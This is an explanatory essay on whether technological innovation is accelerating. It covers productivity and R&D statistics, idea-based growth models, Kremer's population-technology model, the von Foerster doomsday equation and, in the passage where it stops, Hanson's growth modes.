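# Is technological innovation accelerating, and would further acceleration need machines that design their successors?

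## Two claims about accelerating innovation, and how to test them

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves faster and faster because each generation of tools helps people make the next. The architect Daniel Burnham presented a version of it at a London conference in 1910. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that it seemed to approach a "singularity" in human history. Everyday experience fits the idea fairly well, since a ten-year-old phone or solar panel looks dated.

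Economic statistics don't fit well with the claim that innovation is accelerating. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, finds that output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly stable rate of around 2% a year for the past 150 years. Yet Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that the effective number of American researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that spending on research and development (R&D) across its area rose 2.6% after inflation in 2024.

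Growth in most of those countries has gone the other way. In the median member, by OECD figures, output per hour worked grew 2.0% a year in 2001–07, 1.0% in 2008–19 and 0.8% in 2020–24. The United States has done better, though only by its own usual standard. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the agency's newest figure for the period since late 2019, which is 2.2%. (The 3.6% in that headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate. Against the same quarter of 2025 the rise was 2.1%.)

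People who believe in acceleration can answer these statistics by defending either of two claims. They can say that innovation is already accelerating and the statistics measure the wrong thing, or that the real speed-up has yet to come because people still do most of the inventing.

### A claim about history and a claim about machines

The historical claim is that innovation has sped up over the centuries and will keep speeding up; Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is its best-known version. The machine claim is that a further speed-up will come from machines that design better machines, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965. People often treat the two as one thesis about the future.

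Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguished the two claims and observed that they support each other in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. The strong historical claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can use them to predict when a given invention will arrive. The strong machine claim is that each gain in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further gain of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Anyone who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099, with smarter-than-human machines arriving along the way, assumes that those machines won't change the curve.

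Even in their mild forms, neither claim depends on the other. Innovation could accelerate for some decades without machines designing anything important, if more people took up research. Jones points to a large reserve of potential researchers: talented people in China and India whom poverty kept out of laboratories, and women whom other barriers discouraged from inventing. In that case, the historical claim would hold without the machine claim.

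Suppose instead that the growth rate has been steady for 150 years and that human researchers will never raise it. Machines that design their successors might still do so. The record of steady growth comes from economies in which people did the research, so it is only indirect evidence about economies in which machines do it.

The machine claim could also mean either that self-designing machines would be enough to speed up innovation or that they are needed to do so. Each could be true without the other, since something else might also speed up innovation, and the machines might fail to do so even if nothing else could. Both claims depend heavily on what the machines take over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops, in which better technology increases the capacity to produce technology, that run through AI software, chip design and chip manufacturing.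 According to the paper, the software loop will probably close first and the manufacturing loop last, since new factories take much longer to build than new AI models take to train. Someone who doubts that the software loop alone would accelerate innovation could consistently expect an acceleration once all three loops close.

### What "accelerating" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "accelerating" means. The table shows three imaginary technologies. Each starts at 100 and gains 20 in the first decade, but after that their growth differs. The figures in brackets are the percentage growth over the preceding decade.

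| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 (20%) | 120 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| 20 | 140 (17%) | 144 (20%) | 150 (25%) |
| 30 | 160 (14%) | 173 (20%) | 200 (33%) |
| 40 | 180 (13%) | 207 (20%) | 300 (50%) |
| 50 | 200 (11%) | 249 (20%) | 600 (100%) |
| 60 | 220 (10%) | 299 (20%) | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each decade, so the percentage growth rate falls. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each decade, so the doubling time stays fixed, here at about 38 years. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the level, so a technology at 200 grows twice as fast in percentage terms as it did at 100. The last column shows this with the formula 100 × 60 / (60 − t), where t is the year. The first doubling takes 30 years, the second 15 and the third seven and a half, and the curve reaches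 infinity at year 60. No real quantity can do this, so actual growth may follow the curve for a while but must eventually fall below it.

The exponential column is accelerating in absolute terms, with gains per decade of 20, 24, 29, 35, 41 and 50, but not in percentage terms. This ambiguity explains much of the puzzle about everyday experience. *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts American output per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and above $50,000 in 2014. At a steady 2%, output per person would grow by about $60 a year at the start and $1,000 a year at the end. Someone who feels that each year now brings more improvement than a year did in her great-grandmother's time is right, even if the growth rate has not changed.

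A single series can speed up by one standard while slowing down by the other. In the series 100, 120, 142, 166, the gains rise from 20 to 22 to 24, while the growth rates fall from 20% to 18% to 17%. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that something like this has happened to total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each unit of labour and capital combined. He says TFP rises by equal steps, as in the linear column, and the size of the step has changed only a few times, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. His model predicts that in the distant future, gains in living standards will keep getting larger while growth rates fall towards zero.

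A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth*, an internet forum thread, relays a critique of the linear model. According to the critique, exponential curves do better over longer periods, and the linear model's success on recent data comes mostly from its assumptions about random error. The two curves are hard to tell apart over a few decades. An exponential series that starts at 100 and grows 1% a year reaches 135 after 30 years, while a straight line that starts at 100 and gains 1 point a year reaches 130, and a recession or two could hide the gap. The dispute matters less for the question of acceleration, because neither curve has the rising percentage growth rate that hyperbolic growth requires.

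### Technology, research effort and the ratio between them

Testing either claim requires measures of both technology and the work that goes into improving it. Economists write the level of technology, meaning the stock of useful ideas, as A and its growth rate as g. They can't observe A directly, so they usually use total factor productivity (TFP) instead.

In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), American private businesses outside farming produced 2.6% more than in 2024. They used 2.7% more capital and 1.1% more labour, or 1.7% more of the two combined, weighted by their shares of total costs. The extra inputs account for most of the extra output, and the remaining 0.8% (the figures are rounded) is TFP growth.

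Research effort, S, is the number of effective researchers. Research spending grows faster than S when researchers' pay rises, so Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. R&D spending in the United States rose 6%, from $937 billion in 2023 to an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). If skilled workers' pay had risen by 4% in 2024 (an invented figure), research effort would have grown by only about 2%.

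Research effort is also hard to measure. The spending series that Bloom and colleagues use for the whole economy is mostly R&D, but it also includes books, music and films. It leaves out foreign research, although American firms use foreign ideas. That omission would make no sense for a small country. As Jones remarks, nobody thinks that Luxembourg grows only through what its own researchers invent.

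Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. Turn the definition round and it becomes an identity:

growth = research productivity × research effort

Two imaginary economies show how it works:

1 million researchers × 2% per million researchers = 2% growth a year  
4 million researchers × 0.5% per million researchers = 2% growth a year

Both economies get 2% richer every year, but the one on the lower line needs four times as many researchers to do it. If the lower line shows the upper line's economy at a later date, that economy has had to quadruple its number of researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

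An identity is true by definition, so it explains nothing until someone adds a hypothesis about one of its terms. Bloom and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that research productivity stays constant. If it did, a 23-fold rise in effort would have brought a 23-fold rise in growth, and an economy that began with 1% annual growth would now be growing at 23%. Growth has not risen nearly that much, so measured research productivity must have fallen.

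The same equation applies to the claim about machines. Machines that do research add to effort, possibly by a great deal. If they multiply effort by ten while each further advance becomes ten times as hard, growth stays the same. Whether machine-designed successors would be enough for acceleration therefore depends on whether effort grows faster than the difficulty of further advances, which can't be determined from the number of machine researchers alone.

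Bloom and colleagues define one "idea" as whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* published a comment on their paper questioning why percentage growth should be the benchmark. If a research team of fixed size produced the gains in the table's linear column, it would deliver 20 units every decade, yet its measured research productivity would halve, from 20% to 10%, merely because the total had grown. This effect could explain part of any measured decline, but probably not all of it, since Jones calculates from the American data that even gains of a fixed size have become harder to achieve.

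*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) raises a separate objection about timing. Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the number of researchers in the same period, but research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many later years. The objection is sound, but a fixed lag distorts the trend in research productivity only when the growth rate of research effort changes. If results arrive after 20 years and effort grows steadily at 4.3% a year, the average rate in the American data, today's growth comes from a research force less than half the size of today's. Every estimate of research productivity is then too low by the same factor, about 2.3, which leaves the trend unchanged.

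### What each measure leaves out

TFP is a remainder, so it includes whatever the other figures missed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources alongside technological change, and the OECD adds measurement error. In 2024 TFP made a negative contribution to growth in 14 of the 21 countries for which the OECD has data, presumably for reasons other than a loss of technological knowledge.

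TFP can also rise without any new invention. When a country stops shutting capable people out of a profession, or when workers move from badly run firms to good ones, output and TFP both rise. Jones counts this decline in misallocation among the forces that have held American growth above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. The OECD warns that profit shifting can also inflate measured productivity in low-tax countries, with no change in what anybody produces. Multinational companies keep patents and book profits in Ireland on such a scale that the country's adjusted national income was only 57% of its GDP in 2024.

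People who believe innovation is accelerating often object, fairly, that output statistics can miss the value of free goods. A free phone map that replaces a printed atlas can lower measured output while leaving the driver better off, and enough such goods might hide an acceleration. But the OECD's review of the research finds broad agreement that the slowdown since the mid-2000s is more than a statistical artefact, so counting free goods may make the slowdown look smaller without turning it into an acceleration.

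TFP growth also fluctuates. In American business outside farming, it averaged 0.9% a year in 1990–2000, 1.3% in 2000–07, 0.6% in 2007–19 and 1.0% in 2019–25. The latest rate is an acceleration compared with 2007–19 but a slowdown compared with 2000–07. Testing a claim about centuries requires a longer series.

Patents measure invention more directly, but a patent is a legal right, so the count also depends on the law. If a court rules that software can be patented, the count can jump even if programmers are no more inventive than before. Patents also vary enormously in quality, and a raw count gives a new hinge for a cereal box the same weight as a new antibiotic. Firms also keep some of their best methods secret. Bloom and colleagues note that earlier work found a fall in patents per dollar of research, but this may be because firms invent less for their money or because they patent less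 of what they invent.

Counts of scientific papers have a similar problem, except that career incentives distort them rather than law. Researchers publish more when their jobs depend on it, and they can split one result into three articles. Counting citations gives some weight to importance, but citation habits differ between fields and change over time. As reference lists grow longer, a paper of the same merit collects more citations than it would have a generation earlier.

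Technical yardsticks avoid most of this. The number of transistors on a chip is a physical quantity, so court rulings and tenure decisions don't affect the measure. It doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a rate of around 35% a year. Because that rate was steady, even the most celebrated case of rapid progress didn't accelerate in the stricter sense. But transistor counts cover only one product. People choose yardsticks for technologies that are doing well, and those yardsticks miss new kinds of technology, as an index of candle quality would have missed the light bulb. Rapid progress in one product also doesn't carry over to the wider economy. American TFP has grown by about 0.9% a year since 1987, and for much of that time chip density was growing almost forty times as fast.

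## Growth models in which ideas drive growth

Measures of technology and research effort describe the past, but a forecast also needs a theory of how research turns into growth. Economists' models of this process start from an unusual property of ideas, that any number of people can use the same one at once.

### One idea, any number of users

A good is rival if one person's use of it stops another person from using it. A lathe is rival, and so is an hour of an accountant's time. A design for a better lathe isn't, because every workshop can use the same drawings at once. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) contrasts a design with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die, whereas a design can be copied for almost nothing and still be used after its designer dies.

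Nonrivalry, as economists call this property, leads to increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Romer's example is a maker of computer hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers, for a total of 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text gives trillions, evidently a slip.) A second factory with another 100 workers raises the total to 4 million without a second design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million megabytes, so doubling all the inputs would have tripled output.

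In these models, a person's income depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount per person of most other things. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers but can all use the same spreadsheet program. A larger population has to divide its land and machines among more people, but everyone can still use all of its ideas, and more people can look for new ones.

If competition pushed the price of a disk drive down to the cost of making one more, the firm that designed it would never recover its engineers' wages. Inventors in Romer's model therefore hold patents, which let them charge more than the cost of making each unit. A patent on a widget keeps competitors from making it, but they can still read the patent and learn something useful for the next invention. Later researchers use that knowledge for free, which is why growth can go on indefinitely in Romer's model.

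### Growth in proportion to the number of researchers

An ideas production function is an equation for how fast technology improves, given research effort and the technology already reached. Romer assumed that the number of new designs each year is proportional to the number of researchers (strictly, to their combined education and training) and also to the number of existing designs. An engineer today may have had no more years of schooling than one a century ago, but she gets more done because she can draw on a hundred years of solved problems. Dividing new designs by existing designs gives the growth rate of technology:

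g = δS

S is research effort and δ is a constant. The level of technology has cancelled out, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage improvement every year. If 1 million researchers produce 2% growth, 2 million produce 4%, and growth stays at 4% for as long as the extra million keep doing research. A government can therefore raise the growth rate permanently by moving more people into research and keeping them there.

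Romer admitted that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of his model. Growth is unbounded only if the number of new designs is exactly proportional to the number of existing ones, and he chose that form partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He also held the population fixed, so he didn't have to consider the effect of a growing number of researchers. If their number rises by 1% a year, it doubles about every 70 years, and in his model growth of 2% a year becomes 4% after 70 years, 8% after 140 and 16% after 210. This is faster than exponential growth but not hyperbolic. The growth rate rises with time rather than with the level of technology, so technology never reaches infinity at a finite date.

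In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) objected that growth in industrialised countries had shown no such acceleration. American growth had stayed close to 2% a year while the number of researchers multiplied. In *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, Ha and Howitt (2006) reject Jones's alternative model but agree that these facts refute the original one.

### Diminishing returns to ideas

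Jones kept nonrivalry and gave up the exact proportionality. In his version, the number of new ideas each year is δ S^λ A^φ, where A is the level of technology and φ is less than 1. Dividing by A and writing β for 1 − φ gives the growth rate:

g = δ S^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, perhaps because two laboratories spend the year on the same discovery. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because their measure of effort already gives less weight to researchers who are less talented and therefore paid less. They say there is no consensus on the right value, and that it might even exceed 1 if researchers make one another more productive.

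The exponent β measures how much harder each advance makes the next proportional advance. When technology doubles, the growth rate produced by the same researchers falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 0, advances don't get harder, and if λ is also 1, the equation becomes Romer's. If β is 1, the same researchers add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage growth rate halves each time technology doubles. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. Jones puts β at about 3 for the American economy if λ is 1, although estimates for single industries vary widely.

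"Harder" again refers to percentage gains. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show that measured research productivity for computer chips depends heavily on that choice. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips rose 18-fold while the percentage growth in transistors per chip stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold. If an idea means a fixed number of added transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Both results fit Jones's equation with β between 0 and 1, meaning that past discoveries helped researchers add more transistors, but not enough to keep the percentage rate up without more researchers. The choice doesn't affect forecasts, because the equation gives the same path for technology however ideas are defined.

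To find the long-run growth rate, ask what rate could stay constant. As technology improves, A^(−β) shrinks, and S^λ has to grow just fast enough to make up for it. If research effort grows at a rate n, S^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, the difficulty of further advances, A^β, grows at βg. The two cancel out when βg = λn, so

g = λn / β

American research effort has grown by an average of 4.3% a year since the 1930s. If n equals that rate, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, long-run growth is 4.3 / 3.1, or about 1.4% a year.

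An economy that is not on this path moves towards it. At 2% growth, advances become 6.2% harder each year (3.1 × 2) while effort rises by only 4.3%, so growth slows to roughly 1.96% after a year, a relative fall of about 1.9%. At 1% growth, advances become only 3.1% harder each year, so effort rises faster than difficulty and growth picks up.

The formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers but not the number itself. If a country doubles its research force overnight and the force then keeps growing at 4.3% a year, growth jumps from 1.4% to 2.8%, as it would in Romer's model. But faster progress makes further advances harder sooner, so the growth rate falls halfway back to 1.4% in about nine years. Technology ends up 25% higher than it would otherwise have been (2 to the power 1/3.1 is 1.25), but it grows no faster than before.

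How long such a burst lasts depends heavily on β. Jones calculates that in an economy with a long-run growth rate of 1%, growth of 2% takes 14 years to fall halfway back to that rate if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. In the second case, several generations of economists could mistake a temporary speed-up for a permanent one.

In these models, called semi-endogenous growth models, growth comes from research within the economy, but lasting growth needs ever more research effort. Since the share of people who do research can't rise above 100%, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, complains that Jones removed the unwanted acceleration only by removing long-run growth too, because growth dies away when the population is fixed. Jones replies that population, unlike ideas, naturally grows in proportion to itself,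 as bacteria do when they divide. That explains why he bases his model on population growth, but the model still implies that economic growth will die away if the world's population stops growing.

### More researchers, more products

Several economists tried to keep Romer's constant research productivity and still explain why growth hadn't accelerated. Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt all published versions of the same answer in 1998 and 1999. They argued that as an economy gets bigger, its researchers spread out over more products.

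Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote about the history of invention in the 1930s. Gilfillan had noticed that inventors tend to solve the same problem in many different ways. One book from 1901 described 20 alternatives to the mechanism that guided the piston rod in James Watt's steam engine, and another listed 18 radically different methods of contraception. A bigger market has room for more of these alternatives. Customers benefit from the choice, but each method needs its own researchers, and an improvement to one may not help the others.

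If Q is the number of product lines, growth in the simplest version is

g = δ S / Q

A country with 1 million researchers and 1,000 product lines has 1,000 researchers on each line. When its population doubles, it has 2 million researchers and 2,000 product lines. Each line still has 1,000 researchers, so every product improves at the same rate as before. Research productivity measured across the whole economy has halved, even though no researcher has become worse at improving her own product.

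With this change, a constant population can again sustain exponential growth, and a country that moves a larger share of its people into research again grows permanently faster. But the number of products has to grow at exactly the right speed. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, lets the number of products rise with population raised to the power η. Growth is steady only if η is exactly 1. If η is smaller, researchers per product increase and Romer's acceleration returns. If η is larger, researchers per product fall until products stop improving, and the only remaining growth comes from new products, at a rate tied to population growth. Steady growth also requires β to be exactly 0 within each product line.

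The models therefore depend on two coincidences, which seems to count against them as accounts of the very long run but matters less over a few decades. With η at 0.9, doubling the population would raise the number of researchers per product by only 7%. If the population grew by 1% a year, a growth rate of 2% would rise to 2.14% over 70 years, a change too small to detect in real data.

The most direct way to tell these models from Jones's is to follow single products and divide each one's rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it. This ratio should stay constant if research spreads over products as Young supposes, and fall if Jones is right. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell in nearly every case they examined.

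Economy-wide figures can also help distinguish the models if the growth of research effort changes. When it slows, Jones's equation implies that productivity growth must eventually slow too. In the product models, productivity growth does not slow as long as research keeps its share of the economy. Ha and Howitt found that the growth rate of the American R&D workforce had fallen by more than two-thirds since 1953, with no comparable fall in TFP growth. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP every year from 1957 to 2000. They concluded that the evidence favoured the product models, adding that Jones's kind of model kept forecasting a slowdown that did not happen.

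Their data stop in 2000, however, before the slowdown that roughly halved TFP growth after 2007. Their conclusion also depends on how fast the number of products grows. Ha and Howitt assume it keeps pace with the size of the economy, so they measure research as a share of GDP. If it grows only as fast as the population, research per product has risen steeply, because Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort has grown several times faster than the American population. In that case growth should have accelerated, but it did not.

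Herzer's (2022) review of such tests, *Semi-endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, finds much support for the product models, but also limitations in every study, including the use of patents to measure new knowledge. The evidence from single products deserves more weight because it measures the ratio on which the models disagree. An economy may also contain both mechanisms. *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?* (Cozzi, 2023) proves that if growth requires the semi-endogenous part, that part determines the long-run rate.

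### Ideas made from other ideas

Past discoveries might also make research easier. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, like new plant varieties bred by crossing existing ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) retells one of his examples, Thomas Edison's plan for lighting homes with electricity. Edison combined his electric lamp with the existing system for piping gas to houses.

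The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950. Suppose researchers could try every pair each year, and a fixed fraction of the pairs worked. Ten times as many ideas would then lead to about a hundred times as many new ones, so the percentage growth rate would be about ten times as high. In Jones's equation, this amounts to setting β to −1, which makes growth hyperbolic.

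But someone has to test the combinations. A laboratory that can test 1,000 pairs a year could test all 990 pairs of 45 ideas within a year, but the 101,025 pairs of 450 ideas would take it about a century, and further ideas would only add to the backlog. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited much more by people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by their ability to come up with them. Once testing limits progress, progress depends on research effort again. If every test has the same chance of producing one new idea, the number of new ideas each year is proportional to the number of tests, as in Jones's equation with λ and β both equal to 1.

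Faster testing wouldn't necessarily bring back hyperbolic growth, because most combinations are worthless and a new one raises productivity only if it beats the best so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) proves that a combinatorially growing number of trials leads only to exponential growth if the quality of combinations follows a standard thin-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are very rare.

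Suppose, for example, that the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution. The best of 1,000 trials is then on average about 7.5 times as good as the mean, and the best of a million is about 14.4 times as good. A thousand times as many trials doesn't double the best result, because the best result rises only with the logarithm of the number of trials. K ingredients can be combined in 2^K ways, and the logarithm of 2^K is proportional to K, so the best recipe improves only in step with the number of ingredients. If that number grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by roughly 2% a year, even with enough time to test every combination.

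Bazzichi and colleagues add a commercial limit. In their model, ideas from distant fields are harder to combine but bring larger advances when combined. Artificial intelligence helps most with these distant combinations, but it also helps competitors, so each new product's monopoly ends sooner and risky projects become less rewarding. Under some conditions, once machines do more than a certain share of the research tasks, firms turn to safer and smaller steps. Growth may still increase because innovations arrive more often, but in one of the simulated cases it rises and then falls. These results are purely theoretical, but they suggest that making combinations easier to find needn't speed up growth.

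The steady American growth rate is hard to reconcile with a negative β in modern times. But growth sped up before the twentieth century. The economist Michael Kremer found that the record of the last million years fits a model in which a larger population brings faster growth. Jones points out that Kremer also showed that the same record fits an equation with diminishing returns.

### When research effort stays constant, grows steadily or rises with technology

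The models disagree about acceleration mainly because they give β different values. The table assumes that λ is 1.

| Model | Effort constant | Effort grows at a steady rate n | Effort rises with technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant research productivity (β = 0) | Steady growth | Growth rate keeps rising | Hyperbolic growth |
| Diminishing returns (β = 3.1) | Growth rate falls towards zero | Steady growth at n / 3.1 | Accelerates only if a doubling of technology raises effort more than 8.6-fold |
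| Research spread over products | Steady growth if the number of products is also constant | Steady growth if products multiply as fast as researchers | Accelerates only if effort outpaces the number of products |
| Recombination, every pair tried (β = −1) | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth, with infinity sooner | Hyperbolic growth, with infinity sooner |
| Recombination, limited testing (β = 1) | Growth rate falls towards zero | Steady growth at n | Accelerates only if a doubling of technology more than doubles effort |

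With constant effort and β at 3.1, growth falls quickly at first, from 1.4% a year to half that in 23 years, and is below 0.3% after a century. Technology improves by about 70% over that century, whereas steady growth at 1.4% would have quadrupled it.

The last column describes a feedback loop through research effort. Suppose each doubling of technology multiplies effort by 2^k. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λk − β), so it rises if λk is greater than β, stays constant if the two are equal and falls if λk is smaller. In Romer's model, where β is 0, any positive k makes growth accelerate.

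With β at 3.1, growth slows if k is below 3.1 and accelerates if k is above it. If k is 3, doubling technology raises effort eightfold, and growth slows so gradually that technology must improve a thousandfold before the growth rate halves. If k is 4, doubling technology raises effort 16-fold, and growth that starts at 1.4% becomes infinite in about 80 years.

Rising incomes don't create such a loop by themselves. If a country always spends the same share of its income on research, doubling income per person doubles the research budget. But it normally doubles researchers' wages too, so the budget pays for the same number of researchers. For the loop to work, better technology has to lead to more people who can do research, or to machines that can do the work for less than a researcher's wage.

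## Population, output and milestones over thousands of years

For most of history, better technology led to more people. A village that learned to irrigate its fields could feed more children, and a few of those children later improved the irrigation. If this feedback was strong enough, growth should have accelerated along a hyperbola. Several researchers have looked for this curve in estimates of population and output going back thousands of years, and most have found something like it. However, the early estimates are poor, and the curve stopped fitting about half a century ago.

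### An infinite population by November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an equation in which world population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* describes how they fitted 24 estimates of world population, for dates between the time of Christ and 1958, to a rule in which the percentage growth rate rises with the number of people. They reasoned that animals in a crowded habitat mostly compete with each other, whereas people can talk and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive.

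The fitted equation is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time the number of remaining years halves. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, presumes that they named the date in jest. The fit itself was serious, and the table compares it with what happened next. Actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer, and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

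| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Equation's growth over the next decade | Actual growth over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | | |

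The population stayed above the equation's prediction for more than thirty years. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds that the population was still ahead in 1994. It had gained this lead in the 1960s, when it grew faster than the equation required. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts the peak growth rate at 2.1% a year in 1968 and notes that the rate has since halved. The equation required the rate to keep rising, so it began to fail in the 1970s, although the population didn't drop below the predicted level until the mid-1990s. On 13 November 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

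### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his colleagues, who were electrical engineers, had no economic theory of why the growth rate should rise. Kremer supplied one. In his model, output depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land. Whenever income rises above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

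The strength of the loop depends on how quickly land gets crowded. If land's share of output is one-third, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, output per person is proportional to A / p^(1/3), where A is technology and p is population. When technology doubles, income returns to subsistence only after p^(1/3) has doubled too. By then the population is eight times as large and has eight times as many ideas.

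This is the loop through research effort from the growth models, with a k of 3, and it accelerates if λk is greater than β. In Kremer's simplest version, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population, as in von Foerster's equation. Kremer also tried Jones's proposed modification, in which advances get harder. With β at 1, growth still accelerates, though more gently. With β at 3.1, the value that fits modern American data, a k of 3 is slightly too small and growth no longer accelerates. But if land's share was only a tenth, as it might be once the model includes capital, k is 10, well above β, and growth accelerates. Nobody knows land's share in the Bronze Age that accurately, so the theory allows hyperbolic growth but doesn't guarantee it.

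To test the model, Kremer divided estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 into 37 intervals and compared the population at the start of each interval with the growth that followed. Each additional billion people went with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer intervals more weight. The trend is also visible in his growth figures, which rise from less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC to 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

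Any two quantities that rise over time will correlate, which makes the 92% less impressive than it sounds. Kremer answers that an ordinary upward trend doesn't fit the data, because the growth rate itself rose faster and faster. The calendar year, for instance, barely predicts it. Random errors in the estimates would also tend to hide the pattern. If a historian puts the population of some year too low, the growth that follows will look too fast, so a small population will seem to go with rapid growth.

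Technology might also have driven its own growth, independently of population. Kremer calculates that this could produce the same population record, but only if doubling the level of technology raised its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

### What happened when the sea rose

Kremer's other test compares regions instead of dates. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined the continents. The people of the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions started with more potential inventors and should have advanced faster technologically.

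| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

The five regions rank in the same order in technology as in land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if land area made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 120 chance of the regions falling into this order.

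Kremer's model fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When he sets the strength of the loop so that the Old World reaches its actual density, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. Matching the Old World's density also requires a loop more than six times as strong as the one in his population data. He suggests several reasons, including differences in land quality and an estimate for 10,000 BC that may be too low. There are also only five cases, and a larger region has advantages besides more inventors, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Still, the comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on growth rates for ancient times, and the pattern is hard to explain if technology improved at a pace unrelated to population.

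### World output as separate jumps or a single curve

Population is a poor measure of technology once people start getting richer, so later researchers used world output instead. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took 1,000 years to double after the year 0, and the next doublings took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of these ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the following one took even longer.

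*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) argues that this history consists of a few long periods of steady exponential growth, or "modes", with a jump to a much faster rate between them. Hanson fitted two versions of this model to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years. One version adds the modes together, and the other lets each mode replace the last either suddenly or gradually.

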